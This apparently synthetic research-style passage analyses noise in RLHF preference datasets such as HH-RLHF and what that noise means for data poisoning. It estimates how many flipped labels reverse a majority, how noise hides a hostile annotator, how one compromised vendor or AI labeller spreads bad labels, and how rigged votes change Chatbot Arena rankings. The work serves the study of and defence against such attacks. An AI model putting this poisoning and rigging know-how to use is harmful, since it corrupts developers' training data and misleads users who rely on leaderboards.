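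To test whether such labels do harm, *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disagreed with, then trained with DPO. The reversals raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%. On a dataset of summaries, reversing 20% of labels raised it only from 59.4% to 60.2%. The reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled, at least on HH-RLHF, although a judge with the same preferences as the labelling model would also favour the reversed labels.

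Fujisawa and colleagues also made their own estimate of the rate, about 25% for HH-RLHF. This figure is less precise than it looks, because with the same γ their method greatly underestimated the rate in the earlier GPT2-large test. The method's estimate was nearly perfect with Phi-2, the model they used on HH-RLHF, but that test used random flips in a cleaned version of the dataset.

The highest estimate comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used Cleanlab, a tool for finding likely label errors. Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, another human preference dataset, but only 6% of UltraFeedback, 4% of HelpSteer and 1% of PKU-SafeRLHF. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so Cleanlab apparently checked each answer separately. A good answer that lost to a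 better one can then look mislabelled, which may explain much of the 39%.

| Check on HH-RLHF labels | Share of labels in conflict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers (Bai and colleagues) | 37% |
| Average of ten reward models (Wang and colleagues) | 25% |
| One model's preferences (*RLTHF*) | 25% |
| Hölder-DPO's estimate (Fujisawa and colleagues) | 25% |
| Cleanlab, apparently on single answers (Pan and colleagues) | 39% |

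Another common figure, that 20% to 40% of preference pairs are noisy, comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The range summarises results from earlier studies, only one of which is for human labellers (19% to 37% on the MT-bench benchmark). The rest are error rates for AI judges and reward models, so the range is weak evidence about human raters.

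### How much of the noise is honest

Honest disagreement alone could produce numbers like these, without any careless or hostile labelers. Suppose the researchers and crowdworkers in Bai's comparison had the same underlying preferences, and each judgement was an independent draw from them. The 63% agreement rate then implies that between 24.5% and 37% of labels would disagree with the majority vote of a very large group. The lower figure applies if every pair has the same 75.5% majority, since 0.755² + 0.245² is about 0.63. The higher figure applies if people are unanimous on 26% of pairs and almost evenly split on the rest.

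Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier work on summaries in which even researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that, in the same line of work, close contact with the labellers brought their agreement with researchers to about 77%.

Many of these disagreements concern pairs whose answers are about equally good. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs and could call a tie. The two groups agreed on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite answers on only 4.5%. When they disagreed, usually one group called a tie and the other preferred one answer. A dataset that doesn't allow ties would record many of these ties as contradictory preferences.

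Other disagreements reflect real differences in what people want. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in the MultiPref dataset, often because they had different perspectives rather than because someone had made a mistake. The same person can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same person gave on similar prompts. In the PRISM dataset, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these comparisons, though some of the differences may have been justified because the prompts weren't identical.

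Training on correct labels can also teach a model undesirable behavior. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 answers that crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful option in HH-RLHF. They judged 43.7% harmful, 44.5% harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, and 11.8% acceptable refusals or explanations. The raters had often picked the better of two bad answers, so their labels were correct. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the pairs that their method had removed and found that, on requests a model should refuse, both answers often supplied the information and the rankings were inconsistent.

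Honest errors don't always cancel out. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, because the workers weren't expected to check facts. If every new group of raters makes the same mistake, collecting more labels reinforces it. The mistake then affects the reward model in the same way as a hostile rater who always votes for invented links.

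### How noise helps an attacker

Ordinary noise makes a majority easier to overturn. Suppose that 95% of people prefer answer A, but raters carelessly record the wrong choice 25% of the time. A's recorded share falls to 72.5%. An adversary who chooses which labels to flip needs to flip just over 22.5% of all labels, instead of just over 45%, to reverse the majority.

Gao and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on labels with varying amounts of simulated noise. While the noise rate was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A given amount of poison may therefore do more harm in a dataset that is already very noisy.

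Noise also makes a hostile rater harder to identify. If a rater normally agrees with a reference label 63% of the time, flipping 5% of their labels lowers the rate by only 1.3 percentage points. The developer would have to check about 5,500 of that rater's labels for the drop to be twice the standard error. Bai's most active crowdworkers supplied an average of about 3,400 labels each in the first round, and the researchers' comparison covered only about 320 pairs in total. If normal agreement is 90%, the same flips lower it by four points, and about 225 checks are enough.

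Clearer instructions can make such checks more useful. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset labelled by 70 crowdworkers, required at least 90% agreement before accepting a batch. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, partly because the team replaced overly simple criteria for harmfulness. Bai and colleagues instead chose their regular workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, because they thought good writers would also be good judges. That is plausible for honest workers, but a hostile worker who writes well would also pass.

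### Three ways a poisoned share can change

How ε changes as a dataset grows depends on who supplies the bad labels. The table uses illustrative numbers for a dataset that grows from 100,000 to 1 million pairs.

| Source of the bad labels | Bad pairs at first | Share at first | Bad pairs later | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator with a fixed output | 4,000 | 4% | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% of all annotators | 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
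| One vendor that supplies most of the new data | 1,000 | 1% | 37,000 | 3.7% |

In the first row, the developer expands by hiring more people, and the hostile annotator cannot work more hours. If the developer instead asks the existing team to do ten times as much work, the hostile annotator's output also rises tenfold and the share of bad pairs stays at 4%. A fixed number of bad annotators therefore produces a fixed number of bad pairs only if each annotator's output is limited.

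The second row assumes that each new annotator has the same 1% chance of being hostile. As the team grows, the average hostile share stays the same, but a very high share becomes less likely and some poisoning becomes nearly certain. A team of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no hostile annotator, but if it contains one, that person supplies 5% of the data. A team of 200 has only a 13% chance of containing none. A team of 2,000 almost certainly contains some, and their total share is close to 1%.

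In the third row, a vendor supplies 20,000 of the first 100,000 pairs and 80% of the next 900,000, so its share of the dataset rises from 20% to 74%. If someone at the vendor alters 5% of its labels throughout, the poisoned share of the dataset rises from 1% to 3.7%. If a developer sends all the pairs in one language to a single vendor, the poisoned share in that language could be much higher.

Preference datasets commonly depend on a few annotation suppliers. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public preference dataset, used annotators contracted through Scale AI, and its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), used Scale AI and a second company, Translated. Ouyang and colleagues also hired some of their contractors through Scale AI. A compromise at one supplier could therefore affect several developers at once. Relying on a single supplier also makes the risk all-or-nothing. If that supplier has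 a 1% chance of being compromised, the average poisoned share may be the same as when 1% of independent annotators are malicious, but the developer usually gets no poisoned data and occasionally gets a dataset that the attacker fully controls. Buying more data from the same supplier doesn't reduce that risk.

An AI labeller creates the same kind of dependence. A single model can label every pair in a dataset, so a planted preference or an ordinary blind spot affects every pair it applies to. The same can happen with human annotators if they secretly paste their tasks into the same chatbot. If 30% of them do, 30% of the labels share that chatbot's biases, even though hundreds of people seem to have worked independently. Both vendors for *HelpSteer3-Preference* took measures to prevent annotators from using language models.

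### How few votes can change a public ranking

Public leaderboards collect the same kind of data as preference training, and anyone can contribute. Chatbot Arena, the best known, shows visitors two anonymous answers, asks which is better and ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how many votes they had to remove to change the leader. Their method estimates each vote's influence, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm that the leader changes. It may miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also change the leader.

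| Leaderboard | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing these votes moved that version from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Upsets like these have a large influence on the fit for the same reason that a flipped label on a clear-cut pair does.

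The sensitivity seen in Chatbot Arena can arise without an attacker, and it also occurs in sports rankings. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking of NBA teams. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert annotators and its 80 carefully designed questions. But it was also fairly robust with AI judges, so the annotators' expertise can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also compares only six models, and rankings are harder to change when the scores are further apart.

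The largest of these chatbot datasets had the ranking that was easiest to change, so the gap between the top models matters more than the number of votes. Adding honest votes protects a close ranking against a fixed number of hostile votes, but not against hostile votes that remain a fixed share of the total.

A tiny difference in scores can also look important when it changes the leader. Removing two pairs from a training set of this size should barely affect a reward model's predictions. The leaderboard results are therefore evidence about close rankings, not about how many pairs it takes to change a language model's behaviour.

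### Deliberate vote rigging

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min and colleagues simulated attackers who add votes to promote a chosen model. In an idealised test, the attacker knew which models had written the answers and added 20,000 votes. The chosen model rose by about 4 places on average when the attacker rigged only the comparisons that included it, and by about 10 when the attacker rigged other comparisons as well. The second strategy is more efficient because few comparisons include any given model (only 2% with 100 models and random pairing), and votes between other models can still lower the scores of the chosen model's rivals.

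Huang and colleagues report that in the same study a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million, or roughly 0.02%, could significantly change the top of the ranking. They also describe a second study from 2025, by Yangsibo Huang and others, which found that attackers can accurately identify which model wrote an anonymous answer, so anonymity is a weak defence. The second study proposes authentication, limits on how often people can vote, and detection of malicious votes. An attacker who can keep opening accounts could still maintain a fixed share of the votes despite a limit on votes per account.

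Careless voters can also affect the rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. This took far more votes than the targeted attacks, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of random and chosen flips.

### Feedback from ordinary users

Rigged leaderboard votes change a ranking directly, whereas rigged feedback to a chatbot provider affects the model only through training. Even so, Hillel and colleagues changed a model's choice between two statements with a few hundred votes. Surprisingly, the model learns the behaviour from conversations that contain the attacker's special instructions but also shows it in conversations that don't.

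One person can cast a few hundred votes, since 200 votes take 20 days at ten a day. But the largest dataset in the study had 10,000 votes, and a popular chatbot may receive millions. If the provider trains on all of them, the attack resembles the case where the number of poisoned votes is fixed. If it trains on a random sample, many of the attacker's votes never reach the model. A provider that collects 10 million votes and trains on 100,000 uses 1% of them, so an attacker needs about 10,000 votes to get 100 into training. If the pool grows while the sample stays the same size, the expected number of poisoned votes in the sample falls, unless the attacker's votes grow in proportion to the pool.

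### Why real attacks would be hard to count

The studies of rigging and user feedback are experiments, so they show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it. Public reports would be a poor guide to the real rate, because developers rarely publish their preference data, and a company may fail to recognise an attack or prefer to keep it private. Bai and colleagues banned a few workers for very low-quality data, but poor labels alone aren't enough to tell whether someone was careless or hostile. A successful backdoor may leave even less evidence, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

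A lack of public reports of poisoning would mainly be evidence against crude attacks, because many users would have noticed if poisoned preferences had badly damaged a widely used chatbot, even if they didn't know the cause. It would be weak evidence against small attacks on rare topics, and it would not show whether an attacker's share would grow with the dataset.
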